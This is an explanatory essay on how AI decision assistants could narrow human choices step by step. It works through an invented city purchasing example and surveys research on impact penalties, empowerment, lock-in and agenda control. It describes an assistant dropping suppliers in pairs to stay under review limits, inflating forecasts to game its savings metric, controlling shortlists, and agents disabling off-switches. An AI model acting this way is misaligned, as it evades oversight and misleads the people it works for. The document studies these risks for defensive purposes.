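# How AI Systems Could Narrow Human Choices Step by Step and Shape the Measures That Judge Them

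## What the threat model says

A threat model describes what could cause harm, the steps by which it would happen, and the defences it would get past. AI researchers borrowed the term from computer security. In one such model, an AI system that helps people make decisions (or many such systems together) removes options through acts too small to trigger a review, selects which of the remaining options people see, and influences the measures by which people judge its work. People still formally make the final decision, but earlier steps have already settled the outcome. The model has no single founding text. Its parts come from economics, Cold War strategy, social choice theory (the mathematics of how groups decide) and AI safety research, and writers in these fields often use different names for the same thing.

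### A purchasing assistant in an invented city

In this invented example, a city gives an AI system the clerical work of buying road repairs. In January the register of approved suppliers lists 40 firms, ten of them local. The system keeps the register, drafts a shortlist of three firms for each contract, and writes the yearly report on how much money it has saved. A committee of five councillors picks every winner by majority vote and can reject any shortlist. Under a city rule, the committee reviews the register if five or more firms leave it in one month.

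The assistant drops two firms a month. One has let a safety certificate lapse, another answers emails slowly, and a third has left a field blank on a new form. A clerk would accept the reason for each removal. By the end of December, the assistant has dropped 24 firms, nine of them local, and the five-firm rule has never applied.

The committee's *option set*, meaning the actions a person or group can still take at a given time, has shrunk from 40 firms to 16. *Foreclosure* means removing an option or making it so difficult or expensive that nobody will take it. The assistant could foreclose the option of hiring a small firm without striking the firm off the register, by raising the insurance that bidders must carry until a bid costs more than the contract would earn. Each pair of removals is a *sub-threshold act*, an act too small to trigger the review, alarm or approval that a larger one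 would. If the assistant had dropped all 24 firms on one day, the committee would have looked at the register.

A *cumulative threshold* would have caught the loss, because it triggers a review based on total change since a fixed starting point, not on the size of one act. If the city had required a review once ten firms had left since January, the review would have come in May. Such a rule works only if its *baseline*, the state from which people measure change, stays fixed. If the city restarts its count every January, 16 firms becomes the baseline for the second year.

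Besides foreclosure, the assistant can influence the decision through *agenda control*, which is power over which options reach the decision-makers, in what order and in what words. The committee sees only three of the 16 firms, and a remark beside a name ("two late completions") also influences the choice. In a committee of five that decides by majority, any three councillors form a *decisive coalition*, a group whose members can settle the collective choice by agreeing, whatever the others want. The assistant has no vote and belongs to no such coalition, but every coalition chooses among the three names the assistant listed. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) counts agenda control as one of three ways in which people lose collective agency to AI. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough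 checking, strengthens agenda control. Councillors who nearly always take the first name on the list also give up most of their choice among the three.

The third channel is *metric capture*, in which the system being judged influences the measure, the measurement or the judge. The assistant reports savings as the gap between the price it forecast and the price the city paid, so its forecast influences the measurement. If a contract costs $930,000, the reported saving is 7 percent against a forecast of $1 million and about 15 percent against a forecast of $1.1 million. The assistant would influence the measure if it proposed counting price but not how long the asphalt lasts, and the judge if the city auditor relied on its summaries of the contract files.

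Metric capture overlaps with *reward hacking*, or scoring well on a measure in ways that defeat its purpose. If the assistant favours cheap asphalt that fails after two winters, because another department pays for the repairs, it is hacking the savings measure without changing it. Inflating its forecasts would be both reward hacking and metric capture.

### How the channels feed one another

Suppose the committee wants to hire a local firm. In January, the assistant would have to pass over ten local firms to keep them all off the shortlist, and a councillor who knows any of the ten might ask why it is missing. In December, the assistant would have to pass over only one. The shortlist now gives the assistant more power over who is hired, although nobody changed the rules for drafting it.

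Having fewer firms also makes the savings figure harder to check. The city can compare the forecast with a market price when many firms bid, but with only two or three bidders, the forecast may be the only price it has besides their bids. The council reads that the assistant saved 15 percent and gives it more work, such as school meals, cleaning contracts and perhaps the appeals of firms that want to return to the register. Each new task has its own register and review limits, which gives the assistant more room to act below those limits.

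Under the threat model, the loop can still break at several places. A dropped firm can go to a newspaper, a neighbouring city can publish what it pays for the same kind of road, and a councillor can ask for the full register. But these checks may weaken as the loop repeats, because the dropped firm may have closed and the councillor may no longer know which names to ask about.

Part of the worry is *reversibility*, the practical ability to return a decision to people, which requires skills, staff and records. The city has the authority to cancel the assistant tomorrow, but doing so will not restore the January register if the purchasing clerks have retired, the reasons for the 24 removals are in the assistant's own logs, and half the dropped firms have sold their machines.

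### Older versions of the idea

In *The tyranny of small decisions*, the economist Alfred Kahn (1966) named results that nobody chose but that follow from everybody's choices. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) retells the case of the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It was the only reliable way into town in all weathers, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people drove, flew or took the bus when they could. These small choices about single trips left the railway earning too little, and it had to make one large choice about the whole line. It closed the line in May 1959, to its passengers' dismay.

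Kahn argues that if a hundred consumers each choose x, and the market turns their choices into a large outcome X, the same hundred might not have voted for X. The consumer may be "victimized by the narrowness of the contexts in which he exercises his sovereignty". The city's committee is in a similar position because nobody ever put a register of 16 firms to a vote.

Step-by-step narrowing can also involve an opponent. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the phrase in its title to the late 1940s and the Hungarian Communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed to have beaten his rivals by getting them to abandon ever-larger parts of their own party, "cutting them off like slices of salami". Thomas Schelling applied the tactic to the Cold War in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, and illustrated it with a child who is told not to go in the water. The child sits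 on the bank with bare feet submerged, then stands up, then wades, and soon the parents are calling out not to swim out of sight.

The tactic works because most commitments are vague about exactly what would trigger a response. No country starts a war the first time a few drunken soldiers wander over its border, so an opponent can begin below the level that provokes a response, plead accident if challenged, and carry on if not. Each unchallenged step sets a precedent and raises that level. Schelling's landlord is an even closer match for foreclosure by cost. He turns off the water and electricity and waits for the tenant to leave, rather than throwing the tenant out.

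Schelling also noted that salami tactics sometimes fail. He thought the Soviet Union had misjudged how much the United States would tolerate in Cuba. He suggested that a defender who cannot draw a clear line develop a reputation for occasionally reacting when there is no need to. In the city, this would mean spot checks on removals of any size, at times the assistant cannot predict.

In all these cases, the harm depends on the sum of many acts, but the alarm tests each act alone. The acts can also happen at the same time. An assistant that served twelve departments could drop two firms from each on the same morning, and no department would see more than two go. It is also hard to complain afterwards, because anyone who has to name the worst single act can only name something trivial.

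### With a goal and without one

Suppose first that the assistant pursues a goal. Its training rewarded high savings figures, and it has learned to produce them by any method that works. Local firms tell councillors what a road ought to cost, which makes a high forecast harder to defend, so dropping them helps. Dropping many at once would involve the committee, so the assistant drops them in pairs. The system only has to steer towards a result and adjust when something gets in the way. It doesn't need consciousness or ill will, a point Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make about catastrophic AI risk in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*

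Even without the goal, the register still ends the year at 16 firms, one of them local, though nobody planned it. The new bidding form suits firms whose software fills it in. Small local firms fill it in by hand, leave fields blank, and break the city's own rules. The clerks enjoy the quiet. The company that sells the assistant competes on hours saved, and neighbouring cities have bought the product too. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux describes this version on a larger scale, where each decision to delegate may make perfect sense, but thousands or millions of them add up to a situation in which no human is really deciding anything. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, similarly argue that a harmful path can emerge even when user and system both pursue apparently reasonable goals.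 They use the term "trajectory neglect" for when people underestimate such harms because they look only at single outputs, identifiable incidents or vivid catastrophes.

Paul Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes both versions of the threat. In one, machine learning makes people better at getting what they can measure, which could end in a slow-rolling catastrophe. In the other, training produces patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence.

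The December register looks the same either way, but changing the rule might show which explanation is right. If the city lowers its limit so that two removals in a month trigger a review, a system that is avoiding reviews will switch to one removal a month, whereas blank forms will keep arriving at the old rate and trigger a review. A drop to one a month would still not be conclusive, since a clerk tired of paperwork could have told the assistant to stay under the limit.

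The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) makes a related distinction. Loss of control is "active" when AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control. It is "passive" when people delegate important decisions to systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast to allow or encourage meaningful oversight. Researchers also call some active loss of control "unintentional", meaning that humans did not intend it, although the system may still be pursuing a goal.

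The two versions need different evidence:

- Experiments in which AI systems game or rewrite their own scoring bear mainly on the version with a goal, though a system that cheats on one short task has not shown that it would spread a plan over twelve months.
- Experiments on people who choose with AI advice bear on both, because neither version gets far if the committee checks every shortlist properly.
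- Records from systems in use bear mostly on the version without a goal. They can show options shrinking or people overruling the system less often, and they seldom show why.
- Formal models of options and coalitions do not depend on anyone's intentions, so they apply equally to both.
- When developers test a model with help from the same model, metric capture is possible with or without a goal.

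Reviews of the evidence can mislead readers who do not distinguish active from passive loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) rated 19 studies of properties such as reward hacking and strategic deception, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the strength and direction of the evidence, not a probability. Artificial test settings were the main reason the grade was not higher. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier. The review covers only active loss of control by power-seeking systems, so it is not evidence for or against a slow narrowing of human choices that nobody planned.

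### What falls outside the model

The threat model does not require a moment when an AI system seizes control, as many accounts of AI catastrophe do. The most similar large-scale idea is *gradual disempowerment*, the hypothesis that people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step, without a sudden takeover. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues named it in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), and a critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), groups their account with one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh. The threat model has a narrower mechanism and does not depend on this hypothesis. For example, a city can lose control of its road contracts while humanity still controls everything else. A slow process does not rule out a sudden one, and Li and colleagues allow that accumulated effects may contribute to a later catastrophe.

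Ordinary persuasion differs from leaving a firm off the list. When the assistant argues openly for one firm over another, the councillors can still see both, and the losing firm can respond. The distinction is less clear when the order and wording of a list influence the choice, but in principle one can ask whether the people deciding could still find the alternative and hear the case for it. Changing someone's mind is not in itself a sign of harm. As Li and colleagues point out, advice often aims to change what people believe or do, and anyone who alleges harm has to specify the bad outcome and examine its connection to the use of AI.

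The hardest case to distinguish from disempowerment is delegation that people would endorse and can undo. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation alone is not disempowerment, because people may keep effective decision rights, replacement options and institutions able to revise the arrangement. The city council might decide in open session that vetting 40 firms costs too much and that 16 will do. If it keeps its clerks and records, and readmits firms that ask, it has the same short register without the problem described here. Counting the lost options is therefore not enough. One also has to know whether the people concerned would have accepted the combined result and not merely each step, which is Kahn's test, and whether they could reverse it. A council might pass the first test and fail the second by knowingly voting for 16 firms and then letting its last purchasing clerk retire without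 a successor.

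## Formal models of how small steps remove options

Suppose a rule calls for a review whenever one act removes more than 5 percent of the remaining options, and each act removes 4 percent. No act triggers a review. The first act leaves 96 percent of the original options, the second leaves 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92 percent, and the fiftieth leaves 0.96^50, or about 13 percent. Tightening the limit only raises the number of acts needed. Under a 1 percent limit, acts that each remove 0.9 percent eliminate half the options in 77 steps, a number that software handling hundreds of cases a day can easily reach.

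The model can also include a cumulative threshold that triggers a review once total losses from a fixed baseline reach 20 percent. Some environmental laws require a similar cumulative assessment. Five acts remove 18.5 percent and six remove 21.7 percent, so the sixth act triggers a review. But if officials restart the count after every five acts, no review occurs, and fifty acts again leave 13 percent of the original options.

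Engineers who build AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own using software tools) run into the same gap. *Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) calls it a "cumulative sum violation" and gives the example of an agent that buys office supplies. The agent may spend up to $100 per purchase without approval and $250 per day. Three $90 purchases in one day are each within the first limit, but they total $270 and exceed the second. A control that keeps no running total cannot detect this.

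The total also has to cover agents that act at the same time. In the main example of *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026), fifty purchasing agents each manage one product line and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of unhedged exposure in a trading day. One price alert reaches all fifty agents, and each makes a permitted purchase. If each purchase is checked only on its own, the total exceeds the company's limit by a factor of 2.4. A shared budget that every purchase draws down keeps the total within the limit.

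Risk also adds up. Shu and Wei (2026) point out in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* that if each of N acts has a small chance p of causing an irreversible loss, the chance of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a thousand, the chance over a thousand acts is 63 percent. This formula assumes that the acts are independent, but those of the fifty agents are not, because the agents share a price alert. When acts share a trigger, losses happen on fewer days, but several tend to happen at once.

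### What a lost option costs

An option that nobody plans to use can still have value if losing it is irreversible and more information is on the way. Two economics papers from 1974 showed why: *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* by Claude Henry. Arrow and Fisher used the term "quasi-option value" for the value of being able to decide later, when more is known.

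Suppose a city can install an automated purchasing system that is worth 60 today and cannot be undone. It could instead retrain its clerks, which is equally likely to be worth 100 or 20, and so is also worth 60 on average. If the city waits a year, it will learn how much retraining is worth, but the system will then be worth only 55. Half the time it will retrain the clerks and get 100, and half the time it will install the system and get 55. Waiting is therefore worth (100 + 55) / 2 = 77.5 on average, which is 17.5 more than installing the system today.

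The option can be valuable even if the city is unlikely to use it. If the chance of the good outcome were only 15 percent, waiting would still be worth 61.75, although the city would end up installing the system 85 percent of the time. But the gain depends on learning something. In the original example, if the city learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 60, the same as acting at once.

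Small removals are harder to judge because most of them do little harm. If the city has n alternatives instead of one, each with even odds of proving worth 100 or 20 independently of the others, waiting is worth 100 − 45 × 0.5^n. Going from 40 alternatives to six lowers that value by less than one point, going from two to one lowers it by 11.25, and losing the last one lowers it by 17.5. A reviewer who valued every removal correctly would therefore approve most of them, and nearly all the damage would come at the end of the sequence. This supports the view that most of a 40-firm register is unnecessary. But if all the local firms buy from the same asphalt plant, they will succeed or fail together, and for this calculation they are closer to one alternative than to ten.

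### How to measure an option set

The simplest measure of freedom of choice is the number of options. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) derives this measure from three assumptions: all sets with a single option offer equal freedom, two options offer more than one, and adding the same new option to two sets does not change which ranks higher. Together these imply that the larger set always ranks higher and that sets of equal size tie. The usual objection is that counting ignores quality, so sixteen firms that build bad roads count the same as sixteen that build good ones. It also counts two nearly identical firms as two options. The quality problem starts with the first assumption, which implies that a city whose only supplier is excellent has no more freedom than a city whose only supplier is dishonest.

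Computer scientists often measure reachability instead, meaning which states of the world someone can still get to, and how quickly. One version gives the present state a score of 1 and multiplies by a discount factor for each step needed to reach another state. With a factor of 0.9, a state five steps away scores 0.59 and one twenty steps away scores 0.12. The score therefore falls when an option becomes harder to reach, while a count of options stays the same. For example, a firm that must complete twenty steps before it can bid is still on the register, but it is much harder to hire.

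Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed another measure, called empowerment, in 2005. It is the channel capacity between a person's actions and the states that follow, meaning the most information, in bits, that the person's choice of actions could transmit to those states. Someone who can bring about any of k outcomes for certain has log₂ k bits, so 40 firms give 5.3 bits and 16 firms give 4. Someone with a hundred buttons that all do the same thing has zero bits. Equal percentage losses of outcomes subtract equal numbers of bits. Each act that removes 4 percent of the remaining outcomes subtracts about 0.06 bits, so a cumulative threshold becomes a limit on the total bits subtracted.

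Empowerment ignores what people might want and the mistakes they make. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to include both. They list the goals a person might have, estimate the chance that the person would actually attain each one, square those chances, add them up and take the base-2 logarithm. For k certain outcomes, this again gives log₂ k. Squaring favours reliability, so a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth zero. An AI system could use the measure without knowing what anyone wants. In a small grid world, a simulated robot whose only objective was to increase a person's power fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the way in all five training runs.

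Allowing for human error has an awkward consequence, however. Heitzig and Potham calculate that a system using their measure would limit the length of menus, because people choose badly from long ones. Suppose a councillor is four times as likely to pick the firm she wants as any other particular firm on the list. Then the best list, by their formula, has three names. With all 40 in front of her she would hit on her own choice only 9 percent of the time. So the measure can justify the kind of three-name shortlist that gives an assistant agenda control, and the score is the same whichever three names the assistant picks, because all possible goals count alike. The objection about quality has come back. (The order in which options come to a vote is a matter for models of agenda control.)

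The measure also needs a rule for adding up power across people. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives one from axioms that favour the least powerful. At the setting used in the 2025 paper, no gain to one other person can make up for cutting someone from two options to one, but gains to two other people can. If each of them goes from two options to eight, the total rises even though the first person has no choice left.

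Both papers warn against maximising the measure. A system that did so might disable a button that would destroy the system, on the grounds that people need its help, and might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. Heitzig and Potham therefore have the system favour higher-scoring actions without always choosing the highest, in case the measure misses some important kind of power.

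### Penalties for removing options

Much of this work grew out of an older problem with reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. An agent rewarded only for crossing a room quickly may break a vase in its way. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind subtract a penalty from the reward, based on how much the world differs from a baseline. They want the agent to walk around the vase but still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette, so a large enough reward must be able to outweigh the penalty.

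Their measure, relative reachability, compares how easily the agent can reach each possible state s from where it is now and from the baseline:

> penalty = average over all states s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

R is the discounted reachability described above. States that have become easier to reach add nothing to the penalty, and the others add the amount by which their reachability has fallen. An earlier kind of penalty depended only on whether the agent could return to the baseline. It reached its maximum after any irreversible act, so breaking a hundred vases was penalized no more than breaking one.

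Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals and called the result attainable utility preservation. The agent has its main reward R and also a set of auxiliary rewards that it does not pursue. For each auxiliary reward i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the best total the agent could still earn if it took action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing:

> Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|
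>
> new reward = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Scale(s) is the total the agent could earn on all the auxiliary rewards after doing nothing, and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. Taking the absolute value of the difference penalizes gains in ability as much as losses. If only losses counted, an agent could avoid its own shutdown without penalty, since staying switched on makes it better at almost everything.

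The method worked even with random auxiliary rewards, and as few as five were enough. In small grid worlds, agents avoided pushing a crate into a corner from which they could not retrieve it, although no one had specified that crates mattered. Turner and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between goals, since an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many others.

### What a baseline leaves out

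Every such penalty depends on the baseline with which it compares the agent's current state. Using the starting state, the obvious choice, penalizes the agent for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy model of a sushi restaurant in which a dish travels along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent the customer from eating it, which would be an irreversible change. If a purchasing assistant's baseline were last January's supplier register, it would have a reason to keep a bankrupt firm in the register.

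One can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the agent had never acted. This removes the agent's reason to interfere with the customer's lunch but introduces another fault, called offsetting. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

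The step-by-step baseline compares each act only with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalised once for each change, so it has no reason to undo its good work. But once a change has happened, it becomes part of the baseline for the next step. Victoria Krakovna's *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go to the shop. After that, an open door is the default, so the agent has no incentive to close it. Predicting what would happen if the agent did nothing further allows the penalty to cover some delayed effects, such as a vase falling from a high building. It does not solve a second example, in which the agent is driving a car and accelerates towards a red light and a pedestrian. The agent is penalised for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it later brakes.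 From then on, driving straight on is the default, so braking would bring a further penalty.

An agent can get around a step-by-step penalty if it has more than one chance to act. One of the grid worlds in *Conservative Agency* has an off-switch that the agent can disable in either of its first two moves. The penalty for disabling it on the first move is only 1, because an agent that did nothing could still disable it on the second. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 250 at the default settings. The version of the agent that looked only one step ahead failed this test.

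Unlike the 5 percent rule, a step-by-step penalty applies to every act, however small, but it does not grow as options run out. Suppose the auxiliary goals stood for things the city's committee might want, and each removal cut the total by 4 percent. At the default setting of λ = 0.67, each removal would reduce the agent's reward by about 0.027. If a removal earned 0.03, the agent would carry out the fiftieth as readily as the first, even though, by the option-value calculation, most of the damage comes near the end.

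Vika suggests returning to the baseline in which the agent never acted, and preventing offsetting by rewarding the agent for as long as the task stays done. For the city, this would mean comparing its register with the one it would have had without the assistant. Nobody can observe that second register, but a similar city that never bought the assistant might give a rough idea of it.

These faults matter less for a human review than for a penalty. If a cumulative threshold counts a firm's bankruptcy, the city holds an unnecessary meeting where someone explains what happened. An agent that loses reward for the same bankruptcy has a reason to interfere. The difference disappears if the agent's training rewards it for avoiding reviews.

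Heitzig and Potham note that relative reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent can still do, not what people can. Because the purchasing assistant keeps the register and can restore a dropped firm with one edit, a reachability penalty would be close to zero, even though the committee can no longer hire a firm whose name it has forgotten.

### Later work with language models

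The grid worlds of 2018 and 2019 were small enough for agents to learn the value of every state. Agents built on language models work in settings far too large for that. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have mostly dealt with the problem by testing whether a model takes or recognises risky actions, or by using software outside the model to block actions that are hard to reverse.

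Some recent work puts penalties back into training. In *RLVP* (2026), agents lost reward for breaking rules such as "read before you mutate", meaning look at data before changing it. On one benchmark, the penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold compared with training on results alone. It did not make the agents passive, which had been a worry about such penalties. They took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of four. However, the model was small and rarely solved the benchmark with or without the penalty.

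*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) found more of a trade-off. Agents in its experiments could do one another favours, some of which were traps that harmed an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among these traps from 43.9 to 24.1 percent, but the share of all favours that agents granted also fell, from 77.5 to 70.5 percent.

In both experiments, someone had decided beforehand what counted as harm. This works better for deleted files and broken code than for a supplier whose certificate has lapsed. Even a general definition can miss small removals of options. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) counts an action as having side effects if, compared with doing nothing, it changes the outside world in a way the agent cannot freely and instantly reverse by itself. The paper lists database writes as an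 example, but removing an entry that the assistant can restore at will would not count under the definition as worded. A shared budget like the one for the fifty purchasing agents does address how small removals add up, provided someone can say how much of the budget each act uses.

### When people stop choosing the other options

Thresholds and penalties of this kind help little if every option remains available but people stop wanting most of them. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) simulate this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*, using an assistant that is truthful, has no goals of its own and recommends what it expects the person to value most. The simulated person chooses repeatedly among four actions that yield equal rewards in the long run.

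At first the assistant only watches a person choose at random among four actions. The actions give rewards of 1, 4, 10 and 100, with chances of 100, 25, 10 and 1 percent respectively, so each is worth 1 on average. The assistant estimates their values with a standard learning method that gives recent results extra weight. Over 10,000 choices, lucky streaks lead it to rank the third action first 31 percent of the time and the fourth only 18 percent, although their average rewards are equal.

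In the next simulation, the person's values drift at random, as they might through contact with the world, and the person keeps using all four actions about equally. Mitelut and colleagues then let the assistant nudge up the value of whichever action it recommends, by 1/200 the size of the random influence. Over 10,000 steps, the person comes to choose a single action almost every time.

The nudge matters more than its size of 1/200 suggests, because random pushes partly cancel out while nudges in one direction add up. If a typical push has size 1, then 10,000 random pushes add up to something like 100, and 10,000 nudges add up to 50. The assistant also reinforces whichever action is already ahead by chance. The result depends on the assumptions that recommendations permanently raise the value of what they recommend and that nothing, such as boredom, a friend with different tastes or a bad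 experience, pulls the person back. If the model included such a force, the four actions might well survive.

The word "deplete" in the paper's title could also mislead, because the other three actions remain available and the person could return to them at any step. This is closer to metric capture than to foreclosure. The person's total reward is much higher with the assistant than without it, because the assistant has raised the value of the action that the person now always takes. Anyone who judged the assistant by reward would conclude that it was doing very well.

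Mitelut and colleagues tried two remedies. Giving the assistant only the person's original values, without updates, slowed the narrowing but did not prevent it. A hard limit on how far the assistant could move any value preserved the choices, a result they call trivial. Like a cumulative threshold, this limit restricts the total change.

### The Lock-in Hypothesis

The people in that simulation do not influence one another. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when many people learn from one AI system that is also learning from them. It defines lock-in as a belief becoming dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

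In one mathematical model, an AI system and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps taking noisy measurements, and people do not talk to one another. The AI system combines everyone's beliefs, giving each person's a weight of λ1, and broadcasts the result. Each person then combines that result with their own measurements, giving the AI system's result a weight of λ2. People treat the result as independent evidence, although their own earlier opinions went into it, so they count the same evidence twice, and count it again on the next round.

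The outcome depends on whether (N − 1)λ1λ2, the factor by which confidence grows on one trip from the people to the AI system and back, is greater than 1. Below 1, the feedback fades and new measurements bring everyone to the truth. Above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real evidence arrives at a steady rate, so early errors become fixed and the probability of ever reaching the truth is zero. In 15 simulated runs with the product at 1.1, every group settled on a false value, while at 0.9 the groups approached the true value.

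Qiu and colleagues call the condition for lock-in relatively weak. With 100 people and one AI system, it holds whenever both weights exceed 0.1. But this assumes that the AI system gives each person the same weight however many people there are. If it averaged their opinions instead, λ1 would shrink in proportion as the group grew, N would cancel out of the condition, and lock-in would require people to trust the AI system more than their own judgement. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that people tend to reduce their trust as groups grow. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI system learns from sources other than its users, both of which would work against lock-in.

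The researchers then replaced the equations with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that could read all their opinions. On each of four topics, the group moved from divided views to agreement near one end of the scale. Here too, the set-up contributes to the result, because the researchers told each agent how much to trust the authority and gave the group no new evidence about the topic.

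Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through another website over about a year. They extracted the concepts in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured diversity by how widely the messages ranged across the tree. They focused on the 2.5 percent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion. If the feedback loop is real, diversity should fall over time, and faster after each switch to a model trained on newer human data.

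The results are mixed. On those value-related concepts, diversity fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The trend bent downwards at all three version switches for which the researchers had data, although some other measures of diversity gave weaker results for one switch. The researchers also followed the most active 1 percent of users, controlling for user, time and language. All six estimates pointed towards less diversity after a switch, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

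Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they do not know why diversity drops when a new version arrives. A newer model may attract different kinds of requests. What people type into a chatbot is also at best a rough guide to what they believe or could still choose to do. The researchers suggest that companies that run chatbots could test the explanation more directly by randomly assigning users to different versions and following them for longer.

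## Formal models of how control over the options decides the outcome

In December the city's committee can still hire any of the 16 firms on its register, but in practice it hires one of the three it sees. Political scientists debated this kind of influence long before anyone connected it with software. Around 1960, a common way to find out who held power in a town was to list its important public decisions and see whose side won. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that this method misses whatever never comes up for decision. They argued that people also exercise power when they confine public debate to matters that cannot hurt them. One of their examples is a discontented university teacher who resolves to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. The minutes of such a meeting would show no dispute, so a study of whose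 side won would miss the teacher's objection.

Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974). He thought the most effective power shapes what people want, so that they have no complaints in the first place. He discussed Matthew Crenson's study of East Chicago and Gary, two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago adopted air pollution controls in 1949. Gary, which U.S. Steel had built and whose economy it dominated, waited until 1962, and the company hardly had to take part in the debate. Lukes's claim is hard to test because it depends on what the people of Gary would have done without the company's power. Crenson addressed this by comparing Gary with East Chicago.

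*Towards Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI agents. It defines *selection power* as an agent's capacity to influence outcomes by shaping the pool of possible options, controlling which of them it presents, and structuring the framing and reasons that go with each. This is close to agenda control, but it explicitly includes generating the options. For example, an assistant that drafts road designs might never draft one with a bus lane, so that option would be missing even if the assistant presented every design it drafted.

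In their notation, Y is the set of options that the rules allow, and S is the smaller set that the agent shows. They call it "cosmetic alignment" when every option in S satisfies every rule and the logs and explanations are in order, but the outcomes still depart systematically from what the people in charge intended. In the city, every firm on every shortlist might have a valid certificate and an accurate remark beside its name, even though no shortlist all year included a local firm. An auditor who checks only S will find nothing wrong. To detect the problem, she has to compare S with a copy of Y that the assistant did not compile.

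De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz work at the AI lab of the bank Grupo Santander and also tested software that limits an agent's selection power. They think selection power is often a dominant source of risk in regulated, high-stakes fields where decisions are irreversible, but they do not extend this claim to all AI systems.

### The order of the votes

A list that leaves nothing out can still settle the result if the committee votes on two options at a time. Here three councillors have to choose among firms x, y and z:

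- Councillor 1 prefers x to y and y to z.
- Councillor 2 prefers y to z and z to x.
- Councillor 3 prefers z to x and x to y.

Firm x beats y, y beats z, and z beats x, each by two votes to one. The majority's preferences form a cycle, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785, so no firm is the obvious winner. If the committee votes first between two firms and then between the winner and the third, the result depends on which firm comes last.

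| First vote | Second vote | Winner if councillors vote for the firm they prefer | Winner if councillors look ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x against y | winner against z | z | y |
| y against z | winner against x | x | z |
| z against x | winner against y | y | x |

When each councillor simply votes for the firm she prefers, the firm that enters the voting last always wins. In the top row, x beats y and then loses to z. Councillors who look ahead will see that x would lose to z in the second vote, whereas y would beat z. For them the first vote is a choice between z and y, and councillors 1 and 2 prefer y, so y wins. The three orders still produce three different winners, which lets the assistant choose the winner, though foresight changes which order it should choose.

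If three councillors each ranked three options at random, only 12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings, or one in 18, would produce a cycle. Cycles cannot occur when the options lie along a single scale, such as price, and each councillor prefers options closer to her own ideal. The option closest to the ideal of the median councillor (the one with as many others above her as below) then beats every other option.

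Adding a second scale changes this. McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, treated policies as points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as the price of a road and the share of local workers. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers policies closer to it. In such a space, there is almost never a point that survives a majority vote against every other point. When there is none, a finite series of majority votes can lead from any point to any other.

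Someone who controls the agenda can therefore reach any outcome they like, if they know everyone's preferences and everyone votes for the option they prefer in each vote. McKelvey extended the result to much more general preferences in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979). The result also covers outcomes that every voter likes less than some other available policy.

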